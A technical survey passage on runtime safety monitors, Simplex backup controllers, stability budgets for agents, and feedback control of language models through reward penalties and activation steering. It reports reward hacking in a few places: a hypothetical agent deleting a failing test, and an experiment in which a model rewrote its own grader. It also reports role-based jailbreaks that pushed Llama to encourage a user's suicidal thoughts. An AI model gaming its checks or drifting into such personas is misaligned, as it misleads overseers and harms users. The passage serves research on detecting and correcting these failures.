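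A threshold based only on successful runs also can't guarantee that few failures are missed, because a detector that never raised an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates one threshold on both successful and failed runs. The threshold must keep false alarms below a set limit and catch at least a chosen share of failures before they happen. The paper's detector, VLA-TuG, is a small network that takes its input from the internal layers of a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

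Both targets held every time the calibration certified a threshold, compared with 57–71% of the time for the baselines. On tasks absent from the calibration data, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the baselines. That is a large improvement, but the target still failed in 14–60% of certified runs on new tasks, so a factory could not rely on the guarantee without further checks.

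The timing of alarms depends heavily on how researchers label the training data. SAFE, an earlier detector, labels every moment of a failed run as failure, even while the robot was still doing well. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) show examples in which SAFE raises the alarm well before or after the real mistake. They mark the moment of failure by hand, but only in the runs where a preliminary detector is least certain, which saves much of the labour. VLA-TuG discards everything after the mistake, because training on those moments teaches a detector to recognise failures that have already happened.

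### Switching to a backup controller

The multirotor had time to gather more data and plan again after an alarm, but a system about to crash needs an immediate response. Runtime assurance puts a filter between the policy and the plant. The filter passes the requested action through if it is safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student flying an F-16 who passed out in a 9g turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

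Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance primary controller and a simple backup. The safety proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, so the primary controller can be an unverified neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

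The backup needs a forward invariant set within the permitted states, meaning a set that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. Suppose a car can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, and the backup brakes fully. At distance d from a wall and speed v, the car can stop in time if v² is at most 2d. If the car starts at rest 1.75 metres away and the primary controller commands full acceleration, Simplex allows it until the car is 0.875 metres from the wall and moving at 1.32 metres per second. The backup then takes over, and the car stops at the wall.

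Few plants have an invariant set that a designer can write down so easily. A reachability check avoids the need for a large one by simulating the backup during operation:

1. Predict the state after one step of the requested action.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
3. Accept the action if the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a loiter circle for an aircraft.
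4. Otherwise, use the backup's action now.

If disturbances matter, the check must cover every state the system might reach, not just one simulated path. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) do this with mixed monotonicity in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*. They tested it on a spacecraft simulator that rotates on an air bearing. A person with a joystick tried to steer its laser into a forbidden ring, which meant exceeding an angle of 175 degrees.

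The controller updated ten times a second. At each update the filter predicted 0.6 seconds of the person's command followed by 15 seconds of the backup, using 156 sets of reachable states. This took about a millisecond on average. The filter took over when necessary, and the angle never exceeded the limit. This single demonstration shows that the check is fast enough for real hardware, although the proof assumes disturbance torques of at most 0.02 newton-metres about each axis.

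### Changing the action as little as possible

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention than a full switch. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and for which some available action can always keep the state inside. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −c h

for some positive constant c. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy requested.

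For the car, h = 2d − v², and the condition limits the acceleration u to at most −1 + c h/(2v). With c = 1, the filter starts to reduce the acceleration when the car is 1.53 metres from the wall and moving at 0.66 metres per second. With c = 10, it starts when the car is 1.00 metres away and moving at 1.23 metres per second. Simplex doesn't intervene until the car is 0.875 metres away, and then it brakes with full force.

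The designer still has to find a suitable h. The distance d alone would not work as h, because the car's acceleration has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks. By the time the condition required a lower speed, no action could slow the car in time.

Sources disagree about which approach is more prone to chatter, meaning rapid changes in the control signal. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex switching and say that barrier-function filters avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) instead lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters. The amount of chatter probably depends on the implementation, including how often the filter updates. Chatter matters because frequent switching can itself make a system unstable.

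### Handing control back and retraining

An unlatched system returns control to the policy as soon as the alarm condition clears, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. In the traditional Simplex architecture, the backup stays in control permanently.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) adds a rule for returning control to the neural controller, which is retrained while the backup is active. In one simulation, a rover has to reach a target among obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it needs 0.2 metres to brake, and the design adds 0.21 metres of clearance. At that speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next step would leave an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The neural controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres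 away, a larger distance that prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

While the backup drives, the neural controller continues to propose actions, which the rover never carries out. A simulation predicts what each action would do over one time step, and training penalises any that would take the rover to a state from which the backup could not recover it.

Across 10,000 runs, the backup had to step in during 456, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller without a backup from 1,000 starting points:

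| Outcome | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Even three million extra steps of ordinary training improved the controller less than retraining did, plausibly because retraining concentrates on states where the controller gets into trouble. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the gain may be smaller in an unfamiliar environment. The rover still needs its backup, because the retrained controller still made eight unrecoverable proposals in 1,000 runs.

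In a second simulation, an artificial pancreas delivered insulin, and the backup controller switched the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the neural controller, which initially proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it no longer did so in any run.

They also found that a backup can keep a policy from learning to avoid mistakes. On a simulated inverted pendulum, they trained some policies by replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and learning from the replacement. Others learned from the original action with a large penalty. With both reinforcement-learning algorithms they tried, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with the penalty never did. A policy trained behind a filter may therefore depend on it.

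### Overcaution, late handovers and hidden deviations

An overcautious monitor can leave a system with no protection, because its users switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots do this. The requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm but failing to detect a person could leave them badly hurt.

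A monitor can also be overcautious because designers can certify the backup only for a small region. The monitor then has to intervene whenever the policy leaves that region, even if nothing is wrong. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem for mobile robots by choosing among several backups and computing their safe regions for the current conditions. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) addresses overcaution differently, using a vision-language model to examine each anomaly and discard harmless ones, such as an irrelevant change in the scene.

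Even a correct backup can fail if it takes over too late. If the car brakes a tenth of a second after the switching point, it hits the wall at 0.74 metres per second. Designers therefore add a buffer to cover delays and model errors. The artificial pancreas needs a particularly early warning because its backup can stop insulin delivery but cannot remove insulin already delivered.

Some deviations never appear in the monitored quantity. In the earlier example of parameter drift, the tracking error shrank while the adaptive gain moved toward instability, so a limit on the gain would have raised an alarm, but a tube or a cumulative sum on the error would not. Similarly, a robot failure detector that scores erratic movement can miss a robot that moves smoothly toward the wrong object. Xu and colleagues found that their learned failure scores sometimes depended mostly on simple signals, such as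 whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

Combining measurements helps detect deviation. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high, and one of them does not depend on erratic movement. This also causes more false alarms, since two detectors that each have a 5% false alarm rate can together have a rate of up to 10%.

More measurements do not help if they all come from the same faulty sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception, pairing a learned component with a safety component that can work differently, so that they are less likely to fail together. Auto GCAS runs separate checks on its navigation data, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. If it detects such a fault, it disables automatic recovery, and the pilot has to fly without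 that protection.

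## Limiting how fast a system adapts, switches and replans

Switching too often between controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable alone. Suppose the system's state is two numbers, x and y, that should both go to zero, and it can switch between controllers A and B. At each step, controller A halves both numbers and adds 1.5 times the old y to x. Controller B also halves both, but adds 1.5 times the old x to y.

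Starting from x = y = 1, mode A alone first raises x to 2. But y keeps halving, so x then falls to 1.75, 1.25 and 0.81, and eventually to zero. Mode B does the same with x and y exchanged. If the controller changes mode at every step, each mode uses the number that has just risen to raise the other one. The table gives the long-run change in the state over one full cycle through both modes:

| Steps in each mode before switching | State after one cycle, as a multiple of its earlier size |
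|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.009 |

With this regular pattern, the loop is stable only if its dwell time, the time it spends in a mode before switching, is at least four steps.

Adaptation and delay can similarly combine to destabilize a loop. In the earlier example of parameter drift, the loop remained stable with either a rising gain or a short delay, but not with both.

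### The stability budget

In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) combine these effects in one inequality. They consider an AI agent that can retune a controller, switch between controllers, rearrange its own workflow and change its goal during operation. In their proof, they track a Lyapunov function V for the whole system.

If nothing else changes, V shrinks at a natural decay rate γ. Three things can slow this down:

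- Adaptation costs up to L₁ρ, where ρ is the fastest the parameters can change and L₁ is how sensitive V is to such changes.
- Changes of goal cost up to L₂η, where η is the fastest the goal can change and L₂ is the matching sensitivity.
- Delay costs up to βτ, where τ is the total delay and β is the cost per second of delay.

Switching works differently because each mode has its own Lyapunov function. At a switch, the proof has to change from one function to another, which can multiply V by up to a jump factor ν. If switches happen every D seconds on average, these jumps have the same effect as growth at a rate of ln(ν)/D. Reconfiguring the workflow adds a similar term, with its own jump factor and dwell time. The system is exponentially stable if

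γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln(ν_switch)/D_switch + ln(ν_reconfig)/D_reconfig

With an average dwell time of D seconds, the system can switch at most N + T/D times in any window of T seconds, for some fixed N. It can therefore make a few switches in quick succession if it switches less often afterwards.

Suppose V decays at a rate of 1.0 per second, adaptation reduces that rate by 0.3, delay reduces it by another 0.2, and neither the goal nor the workflow changes. The remaining decay rate is 0.5 per second. With a jump factor of 2, the average dwell time must exceed ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.39 seconds. At exactly that limit, V halves between switches and doubles at each one, so it does not decrease overall.

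Without adaptation and delay, the limit drops to 0.69 seconds. If together they reduce the decay rate by 0.9, the limit rises to 6.9 seconds. If they reduce it by 1.0 or more, no dwell time satisfies the inequality.

The delay term is the sum of all latency, including sensing, reasoning, tool calls and the decision to switch. Replacing a model with a slower one therefore uses more of the budget, even if the slower model makes better decisions.

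### Five levels of runtime authority

Eslami and Yu define agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while it runs. They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it. The examples here use the billing agent from the first section:

| Level | What the agent can change | Example | Cost added to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it runs a fixed policy | Follows a set migration procedure | Delay only |
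| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Keeps notes on which edits failed | Adaptation |
| 3 | Which existing controller or tool it uses | Chooses between editing a file and calling a planning tool | Switching |
| 4 | How its components connect | Adds a review step before each edit | Reconfiguration |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of its controller | Decides to rewrite the billing code instead of migrating it | Changes of goal |

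Agency in this sense differs from autonomy. An autopilot that flies for hours without a pilot is still at level 1 if its control law is fixed.

The terms also share one budget, even when different components control them. A learning module may set the adaptation rate while a planner decides when to switch, so neither can check the inequality alone. Eslami and Yu conclude that the components need either a shared budget or a supervisor that limits their combined activity.

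### How well the simulations support the budget

Eslami and Yu tested the budget on a simulated plant with two state variables and two modes, each stable alone. They estimated a decay rate of 0.609, a jump factor of 2.2 and a delay cost of 2.5 per second of delay. Without adaptation, the formula then gives these limits:

| Total delay (seconds) | Average dwell time must exceed (seconds) |
|---|---|
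| 0 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 1.63 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.20 | 7.23 |
| 0.25 | No dwell time is long enough |

According to the paper's text, the observed stability boundary at zero delay was near 1.2 seconds, close to the predicted 1.30. As the delay grew, the boundary moved steadily toward longer dwell times, as the formula predicts.

However, the caption of the same figure gives the zero-delay boundary as about 1.35 seconds. This matters because, if the constants are right, the theorem guarantees stability at any average dwell time above 1.30 seconds.

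The paper gives the matrices for both modes, so readers can check the constants directly. If the system alternates between the two matrices every 1.35 seconds, with no delay term or adaptation, its state grows by 29% per cycle. The growth stops only when the interval reaches about 1.56 seconds. The estimated constants are therefore too optimistic for this pattern of switching. Eslami and Yu took the decay rate from an eigenvalue, which describes how fast the state eventually shrinks but does not capture the initial rise that makes fast switching dangerous.

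The paper also simulates adaptation, switching and delay together. The system converged in the case where the margin left after accounting for all three was +0.217, and diverged in the case where it was −4.662. Both cases are far from the boundary, so they give little information about its exact position. The plant equation printed for these simulations also has no term for the adapted parameter, so it is unclear how much adaptation contributed to the divergence.

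The inequality is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so a system that exceeds its budget may still be stable. Each term assumes the worst case. For example, an update that improves the controller uses as much of the budget as an equally fast one that damages it.

Adaptation can help when agents learn rather than simply react. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated 240 agents that received delayed punishments. Runaway behaviour occurred in 96% of runs with agents that simply reacted to the punishments, 66% with agents that learned from them, and none with agents whose policy was fixed. Learning partly offset the effect of delay here, whereas under the budget it would only use up more of the budget.

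### Rate limits, filters and hysteresis

A rate limit caps how far a parameter can move per second. In the simulated plant, the sensitivity to adaptation is 0.8, so the parameter must change more slowly than 0.609/0.8 = 0.76 per second even if delay and switching have no effect. A low-pass filter on the parameter reduces the effect of any single bad update. Both methods also slow the response to real changes in the plant.

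Slow changes are safe only if every setting the system passes through is stable. In the first section's worked example, if an update rule raises the gain from 0.6 by 0.01 per step, the gain reaches the stability limit of 2.1 after 150 steps. The designer also needs to limit the parameter's range, for instance with the projection described earlier.

Hysteresis is a common way to limit switching, and uses a separate threshold for each direction. Suppose the controller computes a score s that favours mode 1 when positive and mode 2 when negative. With a single threshold at zero, noise can make the controller switch back and forth rapidly. With hysteresis, it switches to mode 1 only when s reaches h, and to mode 2 only when s falls to −h. In between, it stays in its current mode.

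The score has to travel a distance of 2h between switches. If it can change by at most M per second, then

minimum time between switches = 2h/M

For example, if the score changes by at most 0.5 per second, setting h to 0.35 guarantees at least 1.4 seconds between switches, just above the 1.39-second minimum calculated earlier. The rover in the previous section used the same idea. The distances at which its backup takes over and gives back control differ by 0.4 metres, which the rover needs at least half a second to cover, even at top speed.

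The formula fails if the score can jump. For example, a language model might score one tool much higher on one call and another much higher on the next. A timer that blocks new switches until the dwell time has passed would still work, but it could also block an emergency switch to a backup controller. It therefore makes sense to exempt that switch and apply the timer only to the switch back.

### Dwell time between competing agents

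Nobody appears to have tested the full budget on a real agent, but several studies have tested parts of it. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) studied two rule-based programs that manage capacity on a mobile network. One raises the quota for a protected group of users when their data takes too long to arrive. The other saves energy by reducing total capacity when some of it is idle. They ran the experiment on working 5G software with a simulated radio link.

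Each program acted every five seconds, but the full loop delay was about seven seconds. A program could therefore make a second change before seeing the effect of its first. To prevent this, the researchers added an arbiter that accepts a change only if it meets three conditions:

1. The quotas still fit within the total capacity.
2. The same setting has not changed in the past eight seconds.
3. The change is large enough to matter.

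The arbiter cut the average swing in total capacity from 8.4 to 0.4 resource blocks, out of 51 available. The dwell-time rule can account for only a small part of this reduction, because it rejected 11 proposals while the capacity check rejected 537. The protected users missed their latency target more often with the arbiter (93% of measurement periods) than without it (85%).

The experiment is also weak evidence that each program was stable on its own. When the first program ran alone, total capacity stayed constant, but that program cannot change total capacity. The paper reports no run with only the energy-saving program.

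Still, keeping the dwell time longer than the loop delay is a useful rule for software agents. It ensures that each decision takes the previous change into account, and it requires measuring the delay but doesn't require any Lyapunov constants.

### How often an agent should replan

Replacing a language-model agent's plan can have an effect similar to switching controllers. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model plan at different fixed intervals in a survival game and a graph-search task. The model did best at intermediate intervals. In the graph search, it backtracked most when it planned at every step.

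Paglieri and colleagues propose an "instability cost" that rises when a system replans more often or its plans are worse. The switching term in the stability budget similarly depends on how often the system switches and how disruptive each switch is. Switching to a new plan that mostly continues the old one should cause little instability.

This may explain why some agents benefit from constant replanning. *PilotRL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow and update a plan. Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step reduced the success rate by 14.96%.

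Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The robot solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, compared with 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. But when the planner used four times as much computation on each plan, running more rounds of search, the robot solved 34.2 while still replanning every four steps, so better plans made up for less frequent replanning. The simulation assumed that planning took no time, so frequent replanning caused no delays.

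An agent can also wait to replan until something unexpected happens. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting it averaged 2.0 replans per episode and a reward of 1,533. Three other replanning rules led to between 43 and 169 replans, with rewards between 1,480 and 1,510.

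BRACE, a controller presented by Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, sets a minimum time between replans and a minimum time for which the robot must follow each new plan. Repeated failures can override both limits. On a real robot arm, a version of BRACE that also shortened the model's prompts gave these results:

| Task | Success without BRACE | Success with BRACE | Replans per episode without BRACE | Replans per episode with BRACE |
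|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking fruit | 24% | 40% | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Pushing a block | 12% | 32% | 3.8 | 2.2 |

The shorter prompts made replanning faster, so these tests do not isolate the effect of the time limits. In a navigation simulation, BRACE without shorter prompts reduced the share of replans that missed their deadline only from 85.5% to 85.3%, while shorter prompts without BRACE reduced it to 3.6%. In a harder simulated task, using both raised success from 0% to 80% even though the system replanned more often than the baseline, so fewer replans cannot explain the gain. Reducing delay may matter at least as much as replanning less often.

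### Measuring the constants for language models

To apply the budget, a designer needs to know how quickly the system recovers and how much each change can disrupt it. Eslami and Yu say these quantities may be hard to bound for language models, and they leave estimating them to future work. They also don't account for errors in how a model interprets language, which could affect its choice of tools and goals.

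In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026) show how far a live system can depart from its design. They asked teams of five language-model agents to agree on a software design, and told each agent how much weight to give the others' opinions. If the agents had followed these instructions exactly, each round of discussion among all five would have cut their disagreement to 25% of its previous level. Instead, disagreement fell to about 76% of its previous level per round in a team of Claude agents, and rose in two rounds in a team of GPT agents. The researchers could estimate these rates only after the runs, so they couldn't use them to predict whether a team would agree within its token budget.

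A designer can avoid part of this problem by keeping the language model out of the fast control loop. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits while a conventional controller keeps the plant stable. If a call to the model times out, the controller keeps running with its last settings. They describe the lack of formal stability proofs, even for this arrangement, as the field's central open problem. The designer can limit how often the model changes the settings without understanding how it chooses them, but still has to check that the controller is stable under every setting the model could choose.

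## Applying feedback to language models and other generative models

A language model can supervise a conventional controller or serve as the plant, the system being controlled. When it is the plant, the controller corrects the model during training or while it runs.

Most language models write an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe training and use as a set of loops, and a controller can act on any of them:

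| Loop | What the controller corrects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | A penalty for departing from a reference policy |
| Layers | The activations | A small change that keeps a toxicity reading below a limit |
| Generated tokens | The unfinished answer | A choice of words that takes the ending into account |
| Exchanges with the world | The context | A user's request for a more formal version |

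The last three loops are nested. In a model with 80 layers, a reply of 500 tokens takes 40,000 layer updates, and the user can respond only after all of them. A correction in one loop also changes the conditions in the others. For example, a new prompt may change the target of a token-level controller. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that existing controllers work on one loop at a time without accounting for the others.

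### Penalising departure from a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer y and receives a reward R(y). The reference policy is usually the same model as it was before this stage. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers y drawn from π, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

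The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) and then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

To see why, we can solve this equation for the reward, which gives R(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

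If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one earns 1 more than the other, the optimum depends on β as follows:

| β | Odds in favour of the better answer | Its probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

The right β depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward gap doubled to 2, a β of 0.5 would give odds of 55 to 1 and a divergence of 0.60. A designer can instead choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. A simple controller computes the relative error (measured divergence − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. This raises β when divergence is above the target, which strengthens the penalty, and lowers β when divergence is below the target.

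This rule is a form of integral action, because the logarithm of β accumulates past errors until the divergence reaches its target. The rule changes β by at most 2% per update, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 takes more than 80 updates. A faster rule could overshoot, since the policy needs many updates to respond to a new β.

### Why the penalty does not repair a bad reward

The penalty limits how far training follows the reward, whether or not the reward is right. Suppose the billing agent earns 1 point when all tests pass. On one hard bug, the reference policy deletes the failing test once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise leaves the bug unfixed. The optimal policy deletes the test about 0.3% of the time with β at 1, and about 96% of the time with β at 0.1.

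A larger β would suppress the cheating, but it would suppress a rare honest fix just as much, because the formula applies the same multiplier to all answers with the same reward.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a coding experiment by Wu and Tang in which the model could rewrite the program that graded it. Its first attempts to cheat this way failed, and it went back to solving the problems. It returned to cheating once that earned more reward than further improvement. A reward can also go out of date as people's preferences change. One remedy is to correct the reward itself by giving older preference data less weight.

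### Teacher forcing as a complete reset

The reference policy usually comes from training on example text with teacher forcing. At each step the model predicts the next token, and training then supplies the correct text for the following step, whatever the model predicted. Amo Alonso and Pavone interpret this as a feedback correction equal to the correct text minus the text the model would have produced. Such a correction removes the whole error in one step, which control engineers call dead-beat control. In the first section's worked example, a gain of 1.1 would do this by making the error multiplier 1.1 − 1.1 = 0.

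The reset makes training stable. It also makes training fast, because all the correct text is available in advance and the model can process every position in parallel. When the model is in use, there is no correct text to reset to, so errors can compound. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Engineers have a similar problem with physical plants, because a model fitted to data recorded without feedback can predict the plant poorly under feedback.

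Free running, an alternative to teacher forcing, trains the model on its own output, but early in training that output is nearly random, so the updates are very noisy. Scheduled sampling starts with teacher forcing and gradually replaces the correct tokens with the model's own. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own output, but it gives one reward for a whole answer, so the model gets much less guidance about which tokens in a 500-token answer caused a failure.

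### The smallest correction between layers

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding a vector to its activations. Many methods add the same vector every time. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) instead measures a feature of the text, such as its toxicity, and corrects the activations only when the measurement falls outside an allowed range.

Their sensor is a linear probe, whose reading is z = w·h + b. Here h is the list of activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. If z is above the upper limit L, a correction u has to satisfy

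w·u = L − z

Any u is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The second part makes the correction longer without changing the reading, so the shortest correction leaves it out:

u = (L − z) w / |w|²

The same formula works for a lower limit, and inside the band the correction is zero.

If the sensor weights w are (3, 4), the reading is 10 and the limit is 5, the correction must lower the reading by 5. The squared length of w is 25, so the correction is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). It changes the reading by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5. This correction has length 1, whereas changing only the first activation would require a correction of length 1.67.

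A steering method that always added (−0.6, −0.8) would lower every reading by 5. A reading of 12 would fall to 7, which is still too high, and an already acceptable reading of 4 would fall to −1.

### Results on Llama-3-8B and a robot policy

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the method on Llama-3-8B and two other language models. In the middle layers, the sensors correctly classified about 90% of held-out examples for toxicity, just over 80% for sentiment and nearly all for language. The controller brought the activations into the chosen band for every model and task.

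The generated text followed the limit less exactly. Tightening the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations, but even extreme settings did not eliminate them. Switching from English to Spanish worked much better. On Llama-3-8B, a language classifier gave the output an average 98.7% probability of being Spanish. The corrected text stayed about as natural as the original, measured by how well another language model could predict it. The method was less effective when the prompt already had the unwanted property, so the researchers recommend it more for prevention than for recovery.

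Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to π0.5, a vision-language-action model, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot made the preferred choice. The first row comes from 100 simulated runs per method and the others from 50 runs per method on a real robot.

| Preferred choice | No correction | Prompting | Earlier steering method | Feedback on activations |
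|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The correction added only about 1% to the computing time. In the last two tasks, success meant picking up the chosen object, so these runs did not test whether the robot could complete the whole task.

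In another simulated test, the robot had to keep an object below or above a set height while carrying it. Feedback on activations worked, but so did directly limiting the robot's movement commands. Activation feedback therefore seems most useful for choices that no single command determines, such as where to grip a mug.

### Proportional, integral and derivative steering

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds together a term proportional to the current error, an integral term that responds to accumulated past error, and a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that several common steering methods use only the proportional term, so a constant disturbance leaves a permanent error.

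They treat the layers as time steps. At layer k, the error r(k) is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour. The steering vector is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Suppose a single activation has errors of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2 at three successive layers. With proportional, integral and derivative gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the correction at the third layer is 1.2 + 0.35 − 0.03 = 1.52.

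In a test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proportional term alone left a steady error. Adding the integral term brought the error close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. As with L1 control, the integral term can cancel only the matched part of a disturbance.

The next table compares PID steering with Mean-AcT, the proportional method it extends, on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

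| Model | Measure | No steering | Proportional | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic outputs | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| | Perplexity | 13.98 | 14.92 | 15.22 |
| | MMLU score | 53.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic outputs | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| | Perplexity | 9.06 | 9.83 | 9.56 |
| | MMLU score | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Steering clearly reduces toxicity and slightly reduces general ability. The evidence that PID steering works better than proportional steering is weaker, because the difference between them is about as large as the reported uncertainty. The controller gains also need to be chosen carefully, since a large integral gain combined with a small proportional gain made steering unstable, though a little derivative action usually restored stability.

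A more basic limitation is that Nguyen and colleagues use feedback only to compute the vectors in advance, from errors on training examples. The model then adds the same vectors whatever the prompt, so an unusual prompt gets no correction of its own. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a PID controller that uses the current error to adjust selected neurons as a robot moves. Its gains are low because noise in the measured error can strongly affect the derivative term.

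### The assistant axis

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but a model can move away from that character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call this persona drift. The group, which includes researchers at Anthropic, measured it in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 27 to 70 billion parameters:

1. Ask the model 240 questions while it plays each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a hermit or a ghost.
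2. Average its activations for each role that it plays convincingly.
3. Ask the same questions without a role, and average those activations too.
4. Subtract the average of the role results from the default result.

The resulting direction is the assistant axis. A high reading along it means that the model's activations resemble those of its default character.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Readings stayed near the default for coding and writing help, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

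The latest user message mattered most. Its content accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This drift is unlike the parameter drift of an adaptive controller, where a small constant push accumulates, which suggests that an ordinary coding question might bring the model back.

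To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading τ and correct any activation h whose reading falls below it. They add (τ − v·h)v to the activation, where v is the axis scaled to length 1. This is the smallest correction derived above, with only a lower limit. They call this method activation capping and apply it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

On 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw out harmful answers, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping lessened this.

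Many attacks still worked. Without capping, 65% to 89% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may be optimistic.

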